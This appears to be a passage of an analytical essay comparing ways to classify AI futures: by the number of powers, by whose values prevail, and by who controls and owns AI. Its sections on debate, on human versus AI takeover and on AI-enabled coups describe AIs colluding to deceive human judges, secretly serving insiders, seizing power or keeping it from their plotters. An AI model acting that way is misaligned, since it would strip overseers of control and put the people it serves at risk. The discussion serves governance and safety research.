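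There are some reasons to think a few friends would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the friendly AIs and their human allies to small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagined a war for resources between efficient minds and less efficient ones that still enjoy life. He suggested that rival coalitions might bid for the support of anyone who had not yet joined, and doubted that the minds would line up on two opposing sides. If minds could prove that they had bound themselves permanently, some of the weaker ones might join the winning side in return for an irrevocable guarantee.

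A minority's influence depends on how the others are divided. If two hostile blocs each have 45% of the power, a friendly group with 10% can decide which of them wins. If one bloc has 60%, it does not need the group. Humans might similarly tip the balance between two superintelligent AIs that they could not defeat alone, but only if the contest was very close. They would also need some assurance that the winner would keep its promises.

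Rivalry among AIs could help humans even if no AI is friendly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that humans cannot punish but that has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the model, this competition leads it to take less, and humanity avoids catastrophe. This protection may disappear if AIs can produce everything more cheaply themselves, because then they have little reason to compete for human output.

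However, the friendly tenth of the AIs might have less than a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints that keep an AI friendly could make it slightly less capable. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, feared that AIs with no duty to respect human life and property would defeat the ones that protect us. He compared them to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral genetic material that a biologist copied repeatedly in a test tube. The strands lost most of their genes because they no longer had to infect anything and shorter strands copied faster.

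Humans could also die in a war between AIs even if many of the AIs were friendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the danger of becoming a "civilian casualty", and accept that a high enough risk of lasting conflict would make a single AI the better gamble. We can use the table to estimate that threshold, assuming lasting conflict would be fatal to humans. If one friendly AI is enough and the AIs' chances of being friendly are independent, several AIs are safer than one unless the chance of such a conflict is above about 85%. If we need two friendly AIs and the correlation is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 45%. The chance of conflict depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, which is also central to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of whether one AI would defeat the rest.

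### AIs that check each other

Another argument for having several AIs is that people could use them to check one another. In a method called debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposing answers and point out each other's mistakes to a human judge. This fails if the AIs collude to deceive the judge. Two AIs of unrelated design seem less likely to collude than two copies of the same model.

This is a good reason to want several kinds of AI, but they need not belong to different powers. A world government could buy AIs from two developers and have each check the other's work. Five rival states that all used copies of one model would have no independent checker. Rival powers might also make poor checkers for each other, because a state that lends an AI to its enemy has a motive to make it give false results.

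Unrelated designs do not guarantee honesty either. AIs trained on much the same text may have the same blind spots, so that neither would notice the other's error. They could also collude if they both stood to gain from escaping human control and could make credible promises to each other. How well the check works therefore depends on how correlated the AIs' errors are and on their goals.

### What the count has to be combined with

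Each of these arguments can favour either one power or several, depending on facts other than their number.

| Argument | Favours one power if | Favours several powers if |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Rivals cannot enforce agreements | Agreements hold, or each power gains from its own restraint |
| Selection | Good values are a handicap, and fast growers can seize what others own | Good values cost little, or defenders can keep what they have |
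| Single basket | Any one power could destroy everyone | Each power's failures stay within its territory |
| Friendly minority | Humans need most AIs on their side | A few friends are enough, and AIs turn out differently |

The outcome also depends on the character of the powers, as Legro argued about states. Powers that all care about human welfare could more easily agree to limit an arms race, and might not need a ruler above them. If every power were hostile to humans, humans would be unsafe whether there were one power or ten, though rivalry among ten might give them some room to bargain.

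A defender of the axis can still argue that knowing the number of powers helps a planner decide what to ask next, since the balance between attack and defence matters much less once a lone power has no rivals left to fight. This is a good reason to include the number of powers in a scenario scheme. To justify making it the main axis, the defender would also have to show that we can usually tell which number is safer without knowing how easy attack is, how similar the AIs are or what the powers want. None of the four arguments shows this.

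## Whose values prevail as a rival main axis

A world with a single power could have a world government that cures most diseases, keeps the peace and lets people live more or less as they please. It could also have a dictator with just as firm a hold on the planet, who spends its wealth on monuments to himself and on hunting down the grandchildren of his old enemies. In a world with five powers, all five could want their people to do well and settle most quarrels by bargaining. The five could also be AI systems that have no use for people and have divided the Earth's surface among their factories.

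Sorting these worlds by the number of powers puts the world government with the dictator. It seems more sensible, at least for the people living there, to sort by what the powers want, which puts the world government with the five well-meaning powers. Legro similarly objected that counting states leaves out the ideas they live by. A scheme that met this objection would sort worlds first by which goals end up shaping the future.

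In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between who does the work and whose values direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI. Human values could still steer the future if the AIs worked on behalf of humans. This axis is about whose values direct the work, so a world where AI does everything could fall anywhere on it.

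### How narrow is the target?

The axis matters most if small differences in values make a large difference to how good the future is. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that they do in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought. In his rough illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe such as extinction, and the future it then gets is on average 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. These figures are personal judgements. MacAskill once put the average value of a surviving future below 1% of the best possible, and now puts it between 5 and 10%.

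MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 chance of either, and they call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended and nature has recovered. They argue that even this world could fall far short of 0.5 because of a flaw that its inhabitants never notice. For example, people might own vast numbers of digital minds like any other software. If those minds matter morally, most of the population could be much worse off than necessary. If digital minds instead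 had the vote and soon outnumbered humans, anyone who thinks human values are especially important might believe that nearly everything worthwhile had been lost.

A simple model shows how one flaw can remove most of a future's value. Suppose that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78, but its value is 0.02. With five factors that each vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03, and one future in a thousand has a value above 0.48.

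The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, the future with one bad flaw would still score 0.78. Multiplication makes sense for some combinations, since minds that feel nothing may be worthless however many there are. It makes less sense for others, because a happy and free society with little artistic variety has lost something, but probably not nearly everything.

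Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more general argument. Some moral views treat value as proportional to the resources that go to good ends. We could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Other views put a ceiling on value, which seems to make a great future easier to reach, but this changes if goods and bads have separate ceilings. If one happy solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on goods, then one miserable solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on bads. A civilization of ten billion trillion stars would then miss the "mostly great" mark because of a single miserable solar system.

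We can avoid this by subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that has strange results too. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a larger number of happy ones, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless universe into a mostly great one.

It is reasonable to object that this view is too demanding. If the target is narrow, a 60% chance of the best future with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would take the guarantee, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value would be barren or hollow. Our own world without its harm and pain might also achieve only a tiny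 fraction.

The argument is also mostly about the very long run. People with rival moral views agree today that health, education and an end to poverty are good, because these help with almost any goal. Their views lead to different choices once a civilization can build whatever it likes. A planner concerned with the next thirty years can therefore expect people with many different values to favor much the same things, and has less need to ask whose values will prevail.

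### Would everyone's values converge?

Even if the target is narrow, people might reach it by working out what is good and aiming for it. It would then hardly matter who held power at the start. Even a world dictator might reflect, discover what makes a future valuable and bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of their early readers believed this.

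They do not. Much of today's moral agreement, they argue, exists because people have reflected so little. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government pushed hard against it, and in 1890 the church's president said he had received a revelation that the practice should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

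Moral progress is a more hopeful sign, since most societies have abandoned slavery and even dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But we judge this progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Many of these gains also depended on people who could strike, protest and speak for themselves. Chickens can do none of these things, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

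Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual mistakes and so resolve some moral disagreements, but only if people wanted their advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Few people would change their plans because of that suspicion. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it.

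Wealth might make people more generous, because there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes may also have no natural limit. A person could want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more copies of themselves.

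The deeper disagreement is about what morality is. Moral realists think there are facts about what is good that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, careful thinkers might agree on those facts, but the truth could be so alien that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people have only their own starting points and ways of reflecting, with many details to settle. Two people might both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which of the experiences a computer could produce are the happiest. If few possible futures are close to ideal, each could then regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

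This part of the argument depends on the target being narrow. If a future can be nearly ideal without matching somebody's values in every detail, then rough agreement among humans would help a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that humans would converge on the same values while AIs and aliens ended up with different ones. In their view, anything that could bring billions of different people to exactly the same values would have to be something like the strength of the arguments, which would persuade other minds too. If so, we can't tell whether a power has good values just by asking whether it is human.

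### A human or an AI in charge

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson compares takeover by humans with takeover by AI. Either would produce a singleton if it were complete, so the number of powers does not distinguish them. Davidson tentatively concludes that rule by an AI would be less bad.

He starts from the claim that the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He attributes this to their training. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AIs for helpful and considerate answers. Developers can also watch AIs far more closely than any society watches its members.

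But we need to consider the AIs that would seize power, not the average AI. Davidson is much less sure what future AIs will value than what humans value, and this wider spread of possible values can reverse the comparison. As an invented example, suppose we score everyone's values out of 100 and the scores follow a bell curve (so a few fall outside the range). Anyone who scores below 30 would seize power if they could.

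| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |

The AIs have better values on average, but those that would take over have worse values than the humans who would.

Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI, because willingness to seize power has more to do with respect for rules than with final goals. An AI could want people to be happy and still decide to take charge without asking them. If the same 16% of AIs would take over, but disregard for rules has a correlation of only 0.5 with bad values, the AIs that would take over have an average score of 37, which is better than the humans' 26.

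It may be right to keep the human figure low. Davidson expects the people most willing to seize the world to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and some to be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to mishandle threats and other dangerous situations, though good AI advice could prevent that. But a dictator who has won completely has less reason to hurt anyone, since much human cruelty is a means of getting or keeping power.

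In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several readers disputed the premise that AIs will have recognizable and mostly decent goals. Neural networks have often learned something other than what their trainers intended. One that was meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The readers expected such errors to become more common as developers relied more on rewarding AIs for completing tasks. Davidson shares some of this worry. An AI trained mainly on automated tasks may end up caring about making progress, saving resources and writing tidy code, and a future devoted to those could be almost worthless to us.

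The readers also argued about human extinction. One said that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, and that most people want something from others, even if only their fear. This reader added that things can still improve while humans survive under a tyrant. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that we don't know what Hitler would have done if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred.

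This argument is unresolved, and one reader who accepted much of Davidson's reasoning concluded from it that human rule would be better in expectation. The breadth of the labels "human" and "AI" matters more for a scenario scheme. A scheme that used them to stand for good and bad values would count a human sadist's values as good.

### Can good values hold on to power?

Good values also have to survive competition. Carlsmith's main example of rivals that might defeat them is "locusts", which pursue growth for its own sake. All sides would be glad to call off an arms race or a wasteful race into space, but Carlsmith treats locusts as a different danger because they like the race and nobody can offer them anything they would prefer.

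The usual reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced into debates about AI. On this assumption, a power that wants to fill the universe with happy people can gather resources, build defences and bargain in the same way as one that wants to fill it with paperclips, and differ only in what it finally makes.

Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which makes no sense for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, and may stop to think about whether their plans cause suffering while a less careful rival goes ahead. Some powers will not mind if their successors have different values, so they don't have to use resources to prevent that.

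During questions, an audience member observed that bad values can be a handicap too. Carlsmith agreed that he had been slightly unfair in picking the rival best suited to win. Locusts are only a threat if something creates them, and a power that cares about anything besides growth shares our weakness. Carlsmith still thinks there is a steady pull toward locust-like values, because whoever begins to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

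Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. That might mean limits on reproduction, space settlement and military power, all of which he finds frightening. He compares this control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He still believes that the best futures would need a good deal of it.

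Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness, and perhaps a changing variety of ways of life. He thinks we should not take the chance, because it is plausible enough that such a world would be terrible.

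If unrestrained competition selects values in this way, the number of powers helps determine which values prevail. A planner who asked only about values would then miss a chance to influence them early. Values also need resources behind them, as Gorbachev found when his plan for mutual security failed to catch on.

### Dividing a hundred galaxies

One set of values does not always have to prevail over the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is most likely to come through compromise, where some people aim at what is best and trade with others who want something else.

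Suppose two groups have to divide a hundred galaxies. The Homebodies want a pleasant life near Earth. They value the Milky Way at 90 points and the other 99 galaxies at 10 points altogether. The Expanders want as many happy beings as possible and value every galaxy at 1 point. If the two groups split every galaxy in half, each gets 50 points. If the Homebodies take the Milky Way and the Expanders take the rest, the Homebodies get 90 points and the Expanders get 99.

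The weaker group can also gain a lot from trade. Suppose the Expanders start with only 1% of each galaxy, which gives them 1 point. Their share of the Milky Way is worth 0.9 points to the Homebodies, who would give up nearly nine distant galaxies for it. The Expanders end up with almost 10 points. They could get much more if the Homebodies didn't care about distant galaxies at all. But if the Expanders start with nothing to trade, they get nothing unless the Homebodies are generous.

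Compromise is much harder when both groups want everything. If the Homebodies also valued all galaxies equally, each galaxy one group gained would be an equal loss to the other, and their scores would add up to 100 however they divided the galaxies. They could do better only by finding a use for a galaxy that pleased both. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom might agree to create beings that are blissful and wise. If each thought this 80% as good as their own ideal, both would get 80 points instead of the 50 they would get from an even split. At 30%, they would do better to split the galaxies.

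Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such shared goods to be rare among values that call for very specific uses of resources. People with similar aims may have the least to offer each other. For example, two groups that each want the universe to worship their own god cannot build a temple that satisfies both, but either could make a good deal with an environmentalist.

Threats can ruin even a good bargain. Suppose that after the Homebodies and Expanders have divided the galaxies, the Homebodies learn that the Expanders hate suffering. The Homebodies then threaten to fill 1% of the Milky Way with miserable beings unless the Expanders hand over 49 galaxies. The Expanders would lose 60 points if the Homebodies carried out the threat.

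| Outcome | Homebodies | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets half of every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| Homebodies take the Milky Way, Expanders take the rest | 90 | 99 |
| Expanders then give in to the threat | 95 | 50 |
| Homebodies carry out the threat | 89 | 39 |

The Expanders do better by giving in, but they lose everything they gained from the trade, while the Homebodies gain only 5 points. The Expanders could deter the threat by binding themselves never to give in, but that invites a commitment race, and if both sides bound themselves, the Homebodies would carry out the threat.

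Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and that little public writing on the topic exists because publicity might encourage threats. They point out that on many moral views suffering counts for more than happiness, so threats carried out with a small fraction of all resources could cancel most of the good in the universe. People with good values might also lose out because they are less willing to make threats. A legal system could forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to one or that it would last.

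The number of powers matters again here, because a compromise needs at least two parties that can bargain. Suppose one person in a hundred would come to hold the right values, whatever those are. A single ruler has a 1% chance of being one of them, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes some. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore count the concentration of power among the main obstacles to a great future. With a single ruler, though, no power can extort a rival by threatening what that rival values.

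The scope for compromise depends on how many *value systems* have bargaining power, which may differ from the number of powers. A world republic is one power, but a thousand members of its parliament might represent hundreds of moral views and trade votes on them. If the leaders of five rival states all want the same sort of national glory, they have many reasons to fight and not much to trade.

The rules and the timing also matter. Under majority rule, voters could ban something that most of them mildly dislike but a minority values above all else. If everyone bargained today, many people might give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. If they bargained after they had all become enormously rich, they might want the galaxies too, which would make it harder to satisfy everyone.

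### Can two observers agree on the answer?

Different observers should be able to agree on where a world falls on the main axis, which is clearly difficult if the axis is values. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the present world is a catastrophe according to many moral views, each for different reasons. Environmentalists point to the loss of species, socialists to inequality, and opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. These observers might agree on every fact about a future world and still place it at opposite ends of a scale from bad values to good.

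The disagreement extends to who should inherit the future. Moorhouse contrasts "humanity forever" views with views more open to a change in values. A peaceful world of digital minds that have outgrown our morality could be a triumph on one view and a disaster on the other.

A more neutral axis could name the values without grading them, sorting futures by whether liberal values or those of a ruling party, a religion or an AI prevail. Observers would agree more often on how to classify a future, but they would learn less about how good it is, since people who call themselves liberals disagree about digital minds and almost every other question about space. The weakness of the graded version is that "good values prevail" comes close to saying that things turn out well.

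MacAskill says that readers who reject moral facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. More people can then use the essays, but each reader gets a different axis. His other suggestion, which is more helpful to planners, is to aim for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can steer towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He expects viatopia to have little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. An observer could check for these features without first settling what is good, although people would still argue about which decisions were thoughtful.

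Values are also hard to see, so we might learn what a power wants only after nobody can stop it. Rulers have reasons to hide their values, and the pressure to conform that changed Mormon doctrine can make a society look more united than it is. One LessWrong reader noted that humans sound nicer than they act, and expected AIs to do the same once they faced similar temptations. Researchers can try to look inside an AI, but when they replace part of a network with a substitute that does what they think the part does, it often fails to work.

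Finally, the axis would matter much less if values did converge. Every power that was free to reflect would end up wanting the same things, so planners should ask whether powers have time to reflect before they make irreversible decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that convergence is likely, but think we should give the possibility extra weight because our efforts would achieve more if it were true. They imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If nobody's values converge, this would improve the future by about one part in a million of what that person could achieve with total control. If values do converge, they think that person could do more good by helping humanity survive or make better decisions.

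## Who controls a dominant power and how its gains are shared

A world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons, so sorting scenarios by the number of powers puts them in the same category. Sorting by values separates them only if we know what the rulers want, which rulers often hide. Institutions are easier to observe, because we can usually find out who commands the army, who the registered shareholders are and who receives monthly payments from the state.

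Those who command a power decide what it does, including what its AI systems do. Those who own hold the assets that produce income, such as data centres, robots and company shares. Those entitled to a share have a claim on some of that income without owning the assets. Command, ownership and entitlement can combine in many ways, as three invented worlds show.

| Invented world with one power | Who commands | Who owns the AI | Who is entitled to a share |
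|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of private fortunes | An elected parliament | A few thousand families | Nobody else |
| Generous dictatorship | One man | The state | Every resident, in monthly payments |
| Republic with a public fund | An elected parliament | A public fund | Every citizen, in yearly dividends |

Real states also combine different kinds of government with similar ways of managing public wealth. Norway, China and the United Arab Emirates have very different governments, but Fortune (2026) lists all three among the 67 countries with sovereign wealth funds, which invest public assets on behalf of the state.

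A resident of the generous dictatorship may be better off this year than most citizens of the first republic. But the dictator could stop the payments at any time, while the first republic's parliament could vote to tax the families. Whoever controls a dominant power can usually rewrite its rules about ownership and entitlement, so it makes sense to start with who controls it.

### How a few people could take command

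Rulers have always needed other people's help, and the soldiers, clerks and engineers needed to carry out a seizure of power can refuse. When Soviet officials tried to take power from Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

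They identify three risk factors. First, AI systems might be loyal to a single leader. A president who replaced soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only the president could give an illegal order without worrying that people would refuse to carry it out. Second, AI systems might have secret loyalties. An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it seemed to serve its customers, and if the army bought that model, it would be using a system that secretly served that person. Third, a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons that nobody else could match.

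None of this requires AI to escape human control. The AI in such a coup would be aligned with the plotters, and dangerous because it obeyed them. The plotters would still be taking a risk, because they could not rely on humans to supervise the machines that seized power for them. An AI with aims of its own would have an excellent opportunity to keep that power for itself.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, even heads of government or the developers' own executives. Auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with the models. Several independent bodies would have access to the best systems, and developers would have to disclose what those systems can do.

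This is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup with an AI workforce. The safeguards also depend on one another. Training an AI to refuse illegal orders does little good if the president can have engineers retrain it, so somebody outside the president's control has to guard the training process. Somebody also has to decide what the law is when the president and a court disagree.

### One AGI project or several

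Governments can make exclusive access more or less likely by deciding how many AGI projects to allow. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several competing ones.

One argument for merging American AI projects is that the companies would no longer race each other and could spend more time on safety. Another is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned AI. But regulation could also slow the race, and competition has benefits, such as giving companies a reason to find faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

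Merging American AGI projects into one could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it pause at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Pausing would also be politically harder for American leaders who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a single project has fewer systems to defend but is a more tempting target for spies.

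Forethought is more confident that merging the Western projects would concentrate power. No other Western project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the merged project's wrongdoing, and no competitor would push it to sell its best systems to the public. The merged project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several projects could, if only because the President would deal with one project instead of several. Because of this concentration of power, Forethought's tentative best guess is that merging would do more harm than good.

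Whether a country had one project or several would not change the number of powers, as long as its government could overrule every project. But its citizens may be much safer from a coup with five projects than with one, and a scheme that counts only powers would leave out this difference.

### Can checks inside one power replace rivals?

Rival powers can stop a ruler from conquering them, and they sometimes take in refugees, but they seldom protect the ruler's own subjects. Stalin faced powerful rival states throughout the purges, and they did not stop him. Even if five powers were safe from one another, all five could be dictatorships that endanger their own people.

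Rivalry can even weaken domestic checks on power. The United States had several rivals during the Second World War and built the atomic bomb in secret because of them. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, according to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt died.

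Checks inside a single power have a different weakness, which is that a government can reverse them. Forethought points out that a merged AGI project could let outside companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and could have legal limits on lobbying and on its links with the government. These checks would be policies, whereas competition forces a company to keep selling good products whether or not its managers want to.

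Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case in which the first AGI project pulls so far ahead that it becomes a de facto world government. If a company ran the project, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold power over the world, under rules that were not designed for political power. A national government would be more legitimate but could turn into an autocracy. The note therefore favours a coalition of democracies, in which the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could outvote the rest by creating digital citizens.

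The note defends leaving most countries out partly by counting in powers of ten. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented citizens adds eight orders of magnitude, while including all of humanity would add fewer than two more. This may be a reasonable way to measure the range of moral views, which is the argument's subject. But the last step adds nearly eight billion people, who might not accept this as a reason to leave them out.

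Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out the checks in detail for a project modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the suggested nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the data centres with a kill switch. The AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be encrypted in parts, and nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

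Suppose that each of the nine leaders has a 20% chance of being willing to join a seizure of power. If they decide independently, the chance that at least six are willing is about 0.3%. But the American government might pressure the others, or copy the weights before anyone encrypted them, and then the chance would be closer to the 20% for a single leader.

The German kill switch is useful only if nobody can take it away from Germany. If it is that secure, Germany is an actor that the others can't simply overrule, which is close to the definition of a power. Internal checks can therefore restrain a power much as rivals would, provided the people who operate them have their own means to act, such as keys, money or troops. A power with very strong checks of this kind starts to resemble several powers under one constitution.

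Courts seem to be an exception, because governments obey them even though courts have no army. Courts depend on thousands of officials who would refuse to carry out an order that a court had struck down. If AI replaced those officials, the courts would keep their authority only if the AI also refused such orders.

### Why owners could receive almost all income

Honest elections do not determine who receives the income from AI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that nearly all of it could go to those who already own capital, which means everything productive except labour, from scissors to data centres. The paper builds on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

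Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less. Workers become scarce relative to hammers, so their wages rise. Economists call capital and labour "gross complements" when this effect is strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that machines had not been an easy substitute for workers in the American economy. In rich countries, capital owners' share of income has usually stayed between 20 and 40%.

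The correction stops working if robots can do every job. Each additional robot is then useful without an additional worker, however many robots there already are, so the owners' share of income approaches 100%. Wages could still be high in absolute terms, but they would be a tiny part of a huge economy.

Who gains would then depend on who owns the capital, and ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly the inexpensive homes they live in, which are of no use for building robots.

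The gap could also keep growing. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn a return of 10% a year. One saves 90% of the income, so their fortune grows 9% a year. The other saves half, so theirs grows 5%. With continuous compounding, the ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 17 years (18.5 with annual compounding). The saver spends less than the other person for the first forty years. After a century, the saver is about 55 times as rich as the other person, whose fortune has also grown nearly 150-fold.

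This calculation does not depend on the number of powers. Unless somebody intervenes, the ratio grows at the same speed under a world republic, a dictatorship or five rival states. If the saver keeps spending 1% of the fortune each year, a yearly tax of 4% of the fortune, or 40% of the income it produces, would hold the ratio steady.

Trammell and Patel describe several other forces that push in the same direction. Large investors can buy into private companies that the public cannot, and the share of American corporate capital in such companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, but owners may find it easier to use trusts, perhaps with AI trustees, to limit what their descendants can spend. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by giving underused workers modern equipment, but this no longer helps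 if the equipment doesn't need workers.

They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which they call essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances most, because people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend, so taxing inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing other capital. Taxes on land and other natural resources are hard to escape, but they could raise at most about 5% of the world's income, because that is all these resources produce.

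### Replies to the forecast

The economist Tom Holden pointed out that a tax on consumption could also equalize incomes after tax. Trammell and Patel agreed, but replied that such a tax would slow growth in much the same way and leave the ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, as concentrated as before. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) discussed the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global tax can then help. He complained that the argument was easy to lose track of because it combined so many things, including how well machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

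The example of the two owners depends most on the return on capital. If the return fell from 10% to 2% as robots became plentiful, the saver's wealth would grow by 1.8% a year and the spender's by 1%, and the ratio between them would take about 87 years to double. People would then have several generations to respond. Some work may also keep its value because customers want a human to do it, in which case wages would not shrink to almost nothing.

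A researcher who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay thought it too optimistic about human owners. In the researcher's view, new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AIs would understand them better than people do, so the human share of capital might fall to roughly zero. All humans would then lose influence, including the families who started out richest. The forecast about which humans will own everything depends on property law surviving changes that would end most other institutions.

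### Who is owed a share?

In 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the big AI companies. According to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), his first reason is that AI companies train their models on the whole of human writing and art, and the people who made it should receive something in return. If this is right, a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Vermont, though the fund would pay only Americans. The argument also doesn't determine how large the share should be.

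Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would receive voting shares and seats on each company's board. A seven-member commission, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would be in charge. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026) reports that a fund would first pay dividends to all Americans and later support health care, education and housing.

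Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, or about $20,000 per American. If the fund earned 5% a year and paid it all out, each American would get about $1,000 a year, which would help but is far too little to live on. People could live on the dividend only if AI companies grew enormously, as they would in the future Trammell and Patel describe.

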